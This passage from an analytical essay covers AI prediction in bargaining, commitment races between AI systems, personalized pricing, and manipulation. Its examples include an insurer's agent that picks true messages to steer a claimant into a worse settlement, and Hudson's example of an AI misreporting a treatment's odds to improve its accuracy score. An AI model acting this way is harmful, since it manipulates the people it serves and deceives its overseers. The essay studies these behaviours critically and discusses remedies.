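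The AI might also refuse on principle. In the number game, it could always write 5, whatever it predicts. Someone who knows this does best by writing 5 too. The AI loses $1 whenever a person writes 9 anyway, and gains $4 whenever the policy persuades someone who would have written 9 to write 5 instead. It therefore comes out ahead if the policy changes the minds of more than one in five of these people. The policy works only if people believe in it, and they can't read the AI's intentions as it reads theirs. But a company whose AI bargains with thousands of customers can use its record to convince them, and can accept losing a few deals to build that record.

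The AI's best defense may be to choose whom it deals with. In the online discussion of the number game, one reader suggests that a God who foresees everything would refuse to play Chicken. An AI with many possible partners can pass over anyone it expects to write 9. Someone who plans to write 9 then gets nothing, even if the AI misjudges her and plays, because it writes 5 and the total exceeds 10. A person who writes 5 gets $5 whenever the AI judges her correctly. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats the driver in Parfit's desert as a predictor of this kind, and compares modelling a person's decisions to judging her by her reputation.

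Stubborn people do better against threats when the blackmailer predicts well, like the one in Schwarz's example, because such a blackmailer picks victims who will pay and leaves the others with their money. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version in which the victim is a wealthy AI and carrying out the threat would cost each side at least $150 million. A seller also looks for customers who will pay, but a customer the seller passes over goes without the goods.

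### The race to commit first

If the person wins by committing to go straight before the AI makes its prediction, the AI has a reason to commit to its own policy before predicting. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger for agents who care only about the consequences of their choices. They make threats whenever they expect others to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. Among such agents, whoever commits first can get far more than whoever commits second. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, but if both do it at once, they crash.

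An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other has already made it. Suppose a buyer resolves at breakfast never to pay more than $60, and at noon a shop's AI fixes its price at $99 without forecasting what she will do. Neither commitment took account of the other, and the shop loses the sale. To avoid Brams's paradox, an AI may therefore do best to settle its terms before it studies the customer, even though it then makes less use of its ability to predict.

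Kokotajlo mainly worries that agents in such a race will commit before they have thought enough. He imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different standards of fairness. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war. He described these ideas as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held", though he later added that they had stood the test of time.

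The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a simpler example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can see that the other has done the same. Each may prefer to keep its demand unconditional, because promising to back down if the demands clash would give the other AI a reason to demand even more.

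The group's proposed remedy is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Usually the agents make a failed negotiation less harmful but keep their demands the same. For example, two companies whose agents would otherwise end up in a long lawsuit could agree in advance to settle any deadlock by quick arbitration. This works only if neither side responds by demanding more. The group is still studying when agents would agree to such changes.

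In a race to commit first, an AI can usually make a firmer commitment than a person can. Kokotajlo points out that an AI could bind itself permanently by altering its code, while people can hardly ever make a lifelong commitment on a whim. But the person's commitment may be much older. Someone who has walked away from bad offers for thirty years formed that habit without knowing anything about the AI, and the AI can find it in the records it uses to predict her, just as it can find that someone else has always given in.

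### Bargaining over a price

Suppose a seller's AI knows that a desk is worth $100 to a buyer. The desk cost the seller $20, so there is $80 to divide. The AI names a price, which the buyer can accept or refuse. If she will buy at any price below $100, the AI charges $99, and she gains $1 while the seller gains $79. If she will really refuse to pay more than $60 and the AI foresees this, it charges $60, and each side gains $40.

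She can't get the lower price by bluffing. If she says $60 is her limit but would pay $99 rather than go without the desk, an accurate forecast shows that too. Forecasts therefore help buyers with real limits and hurt those who pretend to have them. A buyer who doubts her resolve could leave the purchase to a software agent instructed never to pay more than $60.

The AI also has to believe in the limit. With these numbers, it does better to charge $60 only if it thinks she is more than 49% likely to refuse $99. The AI in Park and colleagues' economic games tended to expect people to maximize their earnings. An AI like that would overlook many real limits, and the buyers who held to them would not get the desk. Those buyers would be better off if the AI could predict them more accurately.

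Setting prices this way is called personalized pricing, and it doesn't hurt all buyers equally. Suppose every buyer values the desk at $100, but some won't pay more than $60 and the others will pay $99.

| Buyers who refuse to pay over $60 | Best single price | Personalized prices | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $99 | $60 and $99 | Those who refuse gain $40 each |
| 60% | $60 | $60 and $99 | Those who don't refuse lose $39 each |

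Personalized prices benefit the seller whether there are few refusers or many. If there are few, a seller who has to charge everyone the same does best at $99, and the refusers get no desk. Personalized prices let them buy one, and nobody pays more than before. If there are many, the best single price is $60, so the refusers unintentionally keep the price low for more accommodating buyers. With personalized prices, the seller can charge those buyers more.

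A law against using personal forecasts to set prices, like the "don't use" rules that Peppet favors, would therefore help accommodating buyers if many others refuse high prices. If only a few refuse, the law would shut them out. The EU has a milder rule for online sales, which requires sellers to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price. Buyers may then look elsewhere, but the seller can still use the forecast.

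A strict limit can also lose her a deal over a small disagreement. If the seller's AI has a fixed policy of charging $70, she gives up a gain of $30 by refusing. She could instead refuse just often enough that the seller gains nothing by asking for more than $60. At $70, the seller makes $50 on a sale, so she accepts slightly less than 80% of the time, which keeps the seller's average profit slightly below the $40 it would make at $60. At $99, she accepts slightly less than 51% of the time. She then buys most of the desks priced a little above $60, and the seller still has no reason to raise its price. But she has to decide with a random device that the AI can't predict, because if the AI could predict that she would accept $99 today, it would charge her $99.

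None of this helps her much if the seller has only one desk and several buyers who would pay $99 for it, because an AI that predicts her limit will sell to one of them instead.

### When each side gains

A person benefits from an AI's ability to predict her if she means what she says and the AI would rather give way than lose her, can't easily replace her, and hasn't already committed itself to refusing. The AI benefits if it gains what she loses, if it has other people to deal with, or if she would accept any offer that left her slightly better off. Both benefit if the AI would like to trust her but can't without predicting what she will do, as long as cooperation is worth more than the resources spent on the prediction and she doesn't decide at random whether to be honest.

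Many deals involve both trust and a price. The translator wants the firm's purchasing agent to foresee that she will deliver, so that it pays her $300 fee in advance. But an agent that can predict this may also be able to tell that she would do the job for $110, just above the $100 her time is worth. If it offers her $110, a reliable translator gains only $10, while one who takes the money and delivers nothing gains $110. Being reliable is then the better policy only if the agent's forecasts are right more than 92% of the time, compared with 60% at the original fee. If the agent used its foresight to push down her fee, it would weaken the reason that foresight gives her to be honest.

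## When influence guided by prediction becomes manipulation

An AI system that can predict a person's choices can use its forecasts to decide what to tell her. Suppose the insurer offers the claimant $1,500 for her water damage if she settles today. A full assessment would take six weeks, and the average payment after one is $1,900 for claims like hers. The insurer's agent is trying to get her to settle and has ten true messages it could send. One says that assessments usually raise the payment, and another says that she could have the money by Friday. The agent forecasts from her emails that nine of the messages would leave her wanting an assessment. The tenth says that an assessor would have to spend a day in her home, where she hates having strangers. The agent sends that one, and she settles.

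The agent hasn't lied to her or threatened her, but it has used its forecast to choose which reasons she will think about. The predictor in Newcomb's problem only fills a box and leaves the chooser to think for herself.

### Accounts of manipulation

People can be manipulated even while they think about what to do, as victims of guilt trips are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses this example to show that it is too narrow to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, which is many people's first thought and how they imagine subliminal advertising works. So the agent may have manipulated the claimant even though she read the message and thought about it. But counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would be too broad, since that would include dressing up for a job interview.

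The insurer might say that its agent had to send some message, so it may as well send the one that works. The encyclopedia uses an analogy to answer a similar defense of nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. A passenger in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a job rival out the door as it closes.

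The philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation can condemn a true message. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The tenth message drew the claimant's attention to something important if she would gladly give up $400 to keep a stranger out of her house. But if she would have forgotten the visit a week later, the agent led her into a mistake. Noggle's recent work centers his account on mistakes, including giving in to pressure against one's better judgment.

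Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Their *Online Manipulation* discusses advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers. The claimant can see the message but not the forecast or the nine messages the agent held back, and she couldn't easily find out about them. It is less clear whether her dislike of strangers is a weakness or just a preference. The definition also doesn't easily cover nagging and peer pressure, which seem manipulative but are done openly.

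The legal scholar Karen Yeung's idea of a "hypernudge" most closely describes the agent's method. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2016) examines algorithms that find correlations nobody would otherwise notice and use them to shape the information people have when they decide. It describes their aim as channelling attention and decisions in the direction the "choice architect" prefers. A cafeteria puts the same fruit in front of everybody, but the agent can arrange the facts differently for each customer and try another arrangement if she hesitates. This ability to adapt explains the agent's power, though a system that reminds patients to take their medicine could work the same way.

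Accounts of manipulation that require a wish to lead someone astray are hard to apply to an AI system, which may not intend anything in the way a human manipulator does. Michael Klenk avoids this difficulty by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator disregards whether the influence reveals any reason to do what he wants. This fits the claims agent well, because it would have sent a remark about the weather instead if it had forecast that the remark would make her settle.

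### If the forecast settles the outcome

Someone could argue that prediction alone makes influence manipulative. If the agent knows that the tenth message will make the claimant settle, then it chooses her decision when it chooses the message. She still deliberates, but her deliberation is one more step in the agent's plan. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks that calling an influence manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. Both descriptions seem to fit better as the forecast gets more accurate.

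But friends and teachers also predict how people will react. A teacher who has taught fractions for twenty years may know which example will show a pupil his mistake, and she uses that one. The pupil can't predict her nearly as well as she predicts him, yet hardly anyone would call this manipulation. She wants him to understand, she would happily tell him why she picked the example, and the example gives him a good reason for his conclusion.

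The agent's influence depends on the claimant reacting differently to different messages, and on how the agent uses its knowledge of those differences. If she would settle whichever of the ten messages she read, the agent could forecast her decision perfectly, but its choice of message would make no difference. The teacher has similar knowledge about her pupil, so the difference between her and the agent must lie in her aim, her openness and the quality of the reasons she gives.

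Sarah Buss doubts that even manipulation does much damage to autonomy, since it usually leaves the victim to make her own choice, and much courtship involves it. Massimo Renzo accepts that the victim still chooses but sees this as part of the wrong, because the manipulator exploits her ability to respond to reasons. His view seems closer to the claimant's case, because the agent needs her to think carefully about the assessor's visit in order to get her to settle.

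### Changing the details

Suppose the agent adds a line saying that it chose this message because it expected her to settle after reading it. The influence is no longer hidden, so it no longer meets Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation. But she may still give the visit too much weight. Seeing all ten messages, including the one about the average payment, would help her more than this disclosure. If she would still settle after reading them all, the agent's selection only saved her some reading, but if she would ask for an assessment, the selection cost her $400 on average. So what she would do after reading all ten seems a better test than whether the agent disclosed its method, though the order and wording of the messages could still sway her.

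Consent can also affect the judgment. A smoker might ask an app to send whatever message is most likely to keep her from smoking that day. She has chosen the aim and knows the method, even if she can't tell which message will come next. The encyclopedia discusses a harder case, in which a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and a friend manipulates her into keeping to that decision. The friend may be right to do it, but it would have been better to find another way. Because the smoker asked for the messages in advance, there is much less reason to wish for another way in her case. A clause about "personalized communication" in the insurer's terms would not have the same effect, because the claimant never agreed to let the agent talk her into taking less money.

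Now suppose that assessments for claims like hers pay only $1,300 on average, and the insurer wants her to settle because a visit costs it $400. Both sides gain from the settlement, so she loses nothing from the agent's choice of message. Most philosophers think that manipulation can wrong even the people it benefits, which is why they still argue about nudges towards healthy food. If the agent would have sent her the same message even when settling was bad for her, she gained only by luck.

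The accuracy of the agent's predictions affects how much power it has. Suppose each of the ten messages has a 20% chance of working on any given claimant, independently of the others. The agent predicts which ones would work on her and sends one of those, or any of the ten if it predicts that none would.

| Accuracy of each forecast | Claimants who settle |
|---|---|
| No forecast, random message | 20% |
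| 60% | 27% |
| 75% | 42% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 100% | 89% |

Even with perfect forecasts, 11% of claimants don't settle, because none of the ten messages would work on them. At 75% accuracy, the messages the agent expects to work do so only 43% of the time. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) explains why such disappointments are common. A system that picks the option with the best predicted result tends to pick one whose result it has overestimated.

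An agent that predicts people less accurately does less damage, but it tries just as hard to steer them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) separates the harm in the process of manipulation, which undermines someone's reasoning whether or not the manipulation works, from the harm in its outcome. Better predictions mainly increase the harm in the outcome.

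### Whether prediction makes AI more persuasive

The table assumes that different messages work on different people. If the same message worked best on everyone, the insurer could find it by ordinary testing and would not need to predict individuals. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that researchers dispute how much people differ in this way, although most scholars think tailored messages are effective.

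AI systems can persuade people even when tailoring is not the main cause. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK discuss policy questions in writing with an AI or a human. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

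The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Its effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

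An earlier set of experiments most resembles the ten messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to choose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 possible replies. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open-source models but only about 0.6 points to that of the leading commercial models of the time, perhaps because their possible replies were too similar. Giving the AI information about the individual added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. The replies didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

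A newer experiment, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), found a much larger effect of tailoring. In it, 240 people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and then ranked them again. For half of them, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values without changing the evidence it used or the ranking it recommended. With this tailoring, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. Adapting the AI's style to each person's personality had no reliable effect.

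The researchers had picked stocks that were about equally attractive, so people had little reason to resist a change. Tailoring also didn't detectably change how likely participants said they were to invest in each stock. But many real decisions are close too. If the claimant is nearly indifferent between $1,500 today and a larger sum in six weeks, a small push could be enough to change the decision.

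Other tests of tailored persuasion had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no evidence that tailored political messages were more persuasive than a single generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), tailored appeals raised donations in one study but not in another, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people considered an invented situation about which they had no prior opinions, and the most persuasive assistant was a neutral one that didn't tailor its arguments. In the bank trial that Nordqvist describes, personalized offers raised take-up by 6% for credit cards and 25% for payroll transfers, though those customers also received more varied messages.

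These results suggest that tailoring adds little to arguments about politics, where the facts are much the same for everyone. It may add more when a choice is close and depends on a person's own circumstances, as the claimant's does, though tailoring an argument to a wrong forecast can make it less effective than not tailoring it at all.

Influence also has to reach people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots covertly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 moved by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a broader set of questions showed a small shift. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21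 points. Four in ten people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention the policy, even after the researchers added features to encourage such conversations.

This is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into conversations about holidays and recipes, but less so about the claims agent. The agent doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up the subject, because the claimant has a decision to make and the insurer's message is about that decision.

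### What to rely on when the AI can't be predicted

The claimant can't work out which message the agent will send, but she can protect herself to some extent if she knows its goal. Suppose seven in ten true facts favor settling when settling is better for her, and four in ten do when it is worse. She starts out thinking settling is equally likely to be better or worse. If she reads one fact picked at random and it favors settling, she should become 64% confident that settling is better. If the agent searched ten facts for one in favor, she should stay at about 50%, because it would almost certainly have found one either way.

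People don't seem to make this adjustment reliably. Participants in the stock experiment noticed that the AI had tailored its arguments and said that it had influenced them more, but they changed their rankings anyway. People also can't count on catching falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought it had made things up. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) therefore explores an interface that points out manipulative tactics to users during a conversation. The interface would have little to flag in the claimant's case, because the agent sent one true sentence.

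She could do better by deciding, before she opens the message, on the smallest sum she would accept. She could also show the offer to an adviser, human or AI, whose fee is the same whether she settles or not. Neither step requires her to understand how the agent works. She could also ask the agent for the strongest reason not to settle. An honest answer would cost the insurer money, so giving one would be some evidence that the agent isn't only trying to make her settle.

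Outsiders can check things that she can't. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could notice when the chatbot starts to answer the same prompts differently. An agent that selects messages for each customer is harder to audit, since two customers may get different messages for good reasons. Auditors could create pairs of test customers who differ only in one respect, such as a dislike of visitors, and see whether the one who dislikes visitors hears more about the assessor.

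The agent can tell from the claimant's emails that she is truthful, and also that she hates having strangers in her home. As with the translator's fee, she has less reason to be honest if the insurer uses what it learns against her. A "don't use" rule of the kind Peppet favors could let the agent read her emails to judge her claim but not to choose how it words its messages to her. It would be better to settle such limits early, because people may change how much they tell a personalized system as they use it. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked language models for advice over five days, and found that personalization affected how they sought advice and shared information.

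### The EU ban and the problem of proof

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. Akbulut and colleagues describe it as covering subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The claimant would have trouble on each point, because the message was plainly visible, her dislike of visitors may not count as a vulnerability, and an average loss of $400 may not be significant.

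She would also have to show that the agent's choice of message caused her to settle. Suppose 1,000 claimants are in her position and the agent's forecasts are 75% accurate. About 420 of them settle, compared with 200 if the agent had picked messages at random. So at least 220 settled because of the selection, and together they lost about $88,000. But nobody can tell which of the 420 they are, and each claimant can prove only that she read a true sentence and accepted an offer. Akbulut and colleagues make the related point that a small harm to each person can add up to a large one for society.

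Evidence of manipulative tactics wouldn't prove harm either. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear when the researchers told it to use them, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the model changed people's minds about as often in both cases, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change. A regulator who counted such tactics could therefore punish systems that have little influence while missing those that have more.

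The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal for a legal right against manipulation. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for this purpose, as long as it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. For systems like the claims agent, a useful rule might concern records more than definitions. If insurers had to record the messages their agents considered, the forecasts for each and the agents' goal, a regulator could see that the agent had rejected the message about higher payments because it expected the claimant to act on that message.

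## What happens when people are told the prediction about them

Suppose the insurer starts telling customers, after a storm, what share of them its agent expects to ask for a full assessment instead of settling at once. Customers who hear a high figure expect a long wait for an assessor, so some of them settle, and the announcement lowers the share who ask for an assessment.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954. All three accepted that a public forecast can alter events, but asked whether it could still come true.

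### Forecasts that stay true once people hear them

Suppose the share of customers who ask for an assessment is 90% minus half the share the insurer announces in its forecast. If the insurer announces 90%, only 45% ask for one. If it announces 45%, 67.5% do. A forecast of 60% is a fixed point, meaning that it is right even though everyone has heard it, because 90% minus 30% is 60%.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point exists whenever the response varies continuously with the announcement. If the insurer announces 0%, the true share can't be lower, and if it announces 100%, the true share can't be higher. So if the true share never jumps as the announced figure rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

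The insurer can approach that figure in this example by repeatedly announcing the share it saw last time. Its announcements move from 90% to 45%, 67.5%, 56% and 62%, getting closer to 60% each time. This method can fail if customers react more strongly. Suppose the share is 150% minus one and a half times the announcement, up to a maximum of 100%. The correct announcement is still 60%, but an insurer that starts at 70% will go on to announce 45%, 82.5% and 26%, and then alternate between 100% and 0% indefinitely. To announce 60% at the outset, the insurer has to know both what customers would do without a forecast and how they respond to one.

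If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% gets them the extra care, so it is much too high. Any forecast of 70% or less leaves their risk at 90%, so it is too low.

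### A person who does the opposite

Large groups usually respond fairly smoothly to a forecast, because people change their minds at different points and each of 1,000 customers moves the total by only a tenth of a percentage point. A single person choosing between two acts can only switch from one to the other. Suppose the agent must tell the claimant either that she will be honest or that she will pad her claim, and she is determined to do the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers (2009) write this as an equation in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. A correct forecast P has to match her act, but her act is always not-P, so a correct forecast would require P = not-P, which has no solution.

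They point out that this doesn't depend on free will, since anyone could program a computer to output 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1. More data wouldn't help the agent. Suppose it has a rule to announce "honest" whenever it can't find a correct forecast. Anyone who knows the rule, including the agent, can then work out that the claimant will pad her claim, but the agent can't tell her so without making the forecast false.

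At the other extreme, if a person always does what the forecast says, either announcement is correct. The agent can also announce a correct forecast to a claimant who would leave out the carpet whatever she heard. Announcing a percentage sometimes helps with contrarians. If the claimant does whatever the agent calls less likely, every figure except 50% is wrong, and 50% is right only if she decides by tossing a coin when she hears it.

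The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that a determined person could defy even a forecast nobody had told her, by working it out herself. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that his argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the person can both finish their calculations. But each has to take the other's calculation into account, so the more one calculates, the more the other has to. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that both can finish. If an AI predicts a person far better than she predicts it, she is unlikely to be the one who finishes. She can defy only forecasts that someone reveals to her or that she can infer from how the AI treats her.

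### MacKay's argument

The brain scientist Donald MacKay thought that people's reactions to forecasts showed that their decisions are real. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who knows the complete state of a woman's brain and can calculate what it will do next. If the scientist describes how her brain controls her breathing, he can adjust the description so that it is still correct after she reads it. But if he describes the part of her brain that will take in the description, her believing it will change that part, so she would be wrong to believe it. MacKay concludes that the description isn't "the truth" about her, because anyone would be right to believe the truth, and that the matter is "logically indeterminate" for her until she decides.

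MacKay accepts that the description may be valid for the scientist as long as the scientist keeps it to himself. This concession weakens MacKay's conclusion. If the agent seals its forecast in an envelope and the claimant opens it only after sending in her form, the forecast could be right every time, and it would be strange to deny that it was true while sealed. Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay's definition of truth would make every statement about future human actions neither true nor false.

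His argument also applies better to descriptions of brains than to forecasts of acts. When a scrupulous claimant reads that she will be honest, her brain changes, but she still leaves the carpet off her claim, so she would have been right to believe the forecast. MacKay does seem right that a person who hears a forecast doesn't have to treat the question as settled. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over forecasts they hear, even if the laws of nature determine everything they do. They don't think people must be unpredictable to be free. Having good reasons to help his neighbor mend a shed doesn't make a man less free, even if someone predicted that he would help.

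### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box hides the prediction from the chooser. If both boxes are transparent, she can see what was predicted, and a contrarian could make either prediction wrong by taking both boxes when she sees the million and only the empty box when she doesn't. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares analyze, the predictor avoids this problem by forecasting only what she would do if she saw the million, and it puts the million in if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind.

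Someone who sees the million can take one box for $1,000,000 or both for $1,001,000. A follower of CDT takes both, as she does in the original problem. A follower of EDT also takes both, because her choice can't be evidence about a box she can see into. The predictor expects this, so they usually find the second box empty and leave with $1,000. A follower of FDT takes one box and usually leaves with $1,000,000.

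She accepts that the money is there, but asks what her decision procedure should output when it sees a full box, a question the predictor has already worked through. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and she would take both boxes if she found the second one empty. A procedure that takes one box on seeing the million is then worth $990,010 on average, and one that takes both is worth $11,000. She reasons that if her procedure took both, the second box would probably be empty.

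Critics think this is among FDT's least plausible recommendations, because the chooser knows exactly what she is giving up. Suppose 1,000 people who would take one box and 1,000 who would take both play the game. About 990 of the first group and 10 of the second will see the million, and each of those 10 leaves with $1,000 more than each of the 990. Schwarz makes this comparison and calls FDT's advice in this case insane. The advice also violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, though his main example is Bomb, in which the boxes are also open.

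The transparent version is awkward for evidential reasoners as well. They like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but Schwarz, discussing an example from Frank Arntzenius, notes that evidential reasoners themselves end up poor in this game. Not everyone finds one-boxing absurd here, though. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many one-boxers agreed after some discussion that their reasoning also applied to transparent boxes.

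A claimant who knows that she is on the fast track is in a similar position, since the track reveals what the agent expects of her. The insurer could instead collect her form before telling her the track. A follower of CDT would still pad the claim, and a follower of FDT would still be honest. But a follower of EDT may be honest as long as she doesn't know her track, because her honesty is then evidence that she is on the fast one.

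### Choosing among several correct forecasts

Sometimes several different forecasts would each be correct if announced. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out to be correct. Depositors would much prefer 10%, but an AI that only has to be accurate could announce any of the three.

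The AI's choice may depend on how its developers score it. They would normally use a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it believes. One such rule penalizes squared error, the measure the lender in the earlier example used for its default forecasts. But proper scoring rules are designed for forecasts that don't affect the outcome. The table applies the squared-error rule to the bank, using the response that Oesterheld and colleagues assume.

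| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one 95% likely. This forecast is less accurate than the three fixed points, where the announced chance matches the true one, but it scores better because near-certain events are easier to forecast. If depositors responded differently, a reassuring announcement might score best, but the score doesn't depend on which outcome they want.

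Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring it as close to a fixed point as they like, as long as the forecast's influence on the outcome is limited. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. A performatively stable forecast, which retraining would leave unchanged, is a fixed point in their setting, but it needn't be the one people would choose.

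In Hudson's intensive care example, the best-scoring forecast is exactly a 70% chance of death, just low enough that the patient gets no extra care. That care would have reduced deaths from 90 to 20 in every 100 such patients.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with the extra care and one without, and then decide. Hudson explains why this also fails when the AI is rewarded for accuracy. Suppose a patient can choose between a treatment that works half the time and one that works a quarter of the time. If the AI reports both figures honestly, she picks the first, and the AI's average squared error is 0.25. If it falsely reports that the first works only 20% of the time, she picks the second, and its error falls to 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie, because she never tries the first treatment.

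His solution is to use two AI systems and reward each for how much more accurate it is than the other. Neither then gains by steering the patient towards the more predictable treatment, because that makes the forecast easier for both. If one understates the better treatment's chance of working, the other can report the true figure, get her to choose that treatment, and win. Hudson proves that this works when both systems know the true probabilities. He tested it in a toy environment, where it also removed manipulative behavior the models had already learned. It might work less well if both systems made the same mistakes.

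A model that learns only from old records can't improve its score by changing what people do, since the events in them are over. But Hudson describes several ways an AI might still come to do this. For example, companies might keep whichever models score best in use, which would favor models that make customers more predictable, even if nobody intended this.

### Forecasts that hide their own effects

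A self-fulfilling forecast can look excellent in the records. Suppose a hospital stops intensive treatment for patients whose forecast risk of dying is above 90%. For one type of patient, the risk is 60% with treatment and 99% without it. If the model forecasts 60%, the hospital treats these patients and 60 out of 100 die. If it forecasts 99%, the hospital stops treatment and 99 die. Both forecasts are correct, and the second has a much smaller squared error. To find out that 39 of those 99 patients could have lived with treatment, the hospital would have to keep treating some patients of this type despite the forecast.

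A school could make the same mistake by moving pupils whom a model expects to fail into classes that don't prepare them for the exam. If it gave them extra tutoring instead, more of them would pass and the model would seem to have been wrong. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) mention in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* that pandemic forecasts can lose the public's trust when people take precautions and the predicted outbreak doesn't happen. The hospital and the school are invented examples. They show that records of accuracy can't distinguish a good forecast from a harmful one, but they don't show how often this happens.

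Góis and colleagues use a mathematical model and simulations to study how public forecasts affect cooperation. Their players face a collective-risk dilemma, in which everyone may lose their money unless enough of them contribute to preventing a disaster. Suppose that every year, ten households need five contributors to put up a temporary flood wall, and a forecaster publishes a list of who will contribute. Each household trusts the list and pays only if exactly four others are on it, because then its own contribution decides whether the wall gets built.

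| Households on the list | Households that contribute |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 0 |

A list of five names and an empty list are both correct, but the wall gets built only with the list of five. Suppose the forecaster starts with a random list and updates it each year to match what the households did the year before. If the first list has four names, six households contribute and the wall gets built, but the forecaster then lists those six, and the next year nobody contributes. The wall gets built every year only if the first list has exactly five names. If the first list is equally likely to have any number of names from 0 to 10, there is a 10 in 11 chance that the forecaster ends up correctly predicting every year that nobody will contribute, and no wall gets built.

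Góis and colleagues prove that in larger groups, this kind of updating almost always ends with nobody cooperating. They also simulate networks of 20 players who trust the forecaster less after it gets a forecast wrong. A forecaster trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless the groups needed few contributors. One trained to help the groups succeed produced more cooperation, but its forecasts were less accurate. Real people might do better, since many contribute out of fairness or habit, unlike the players in the model.

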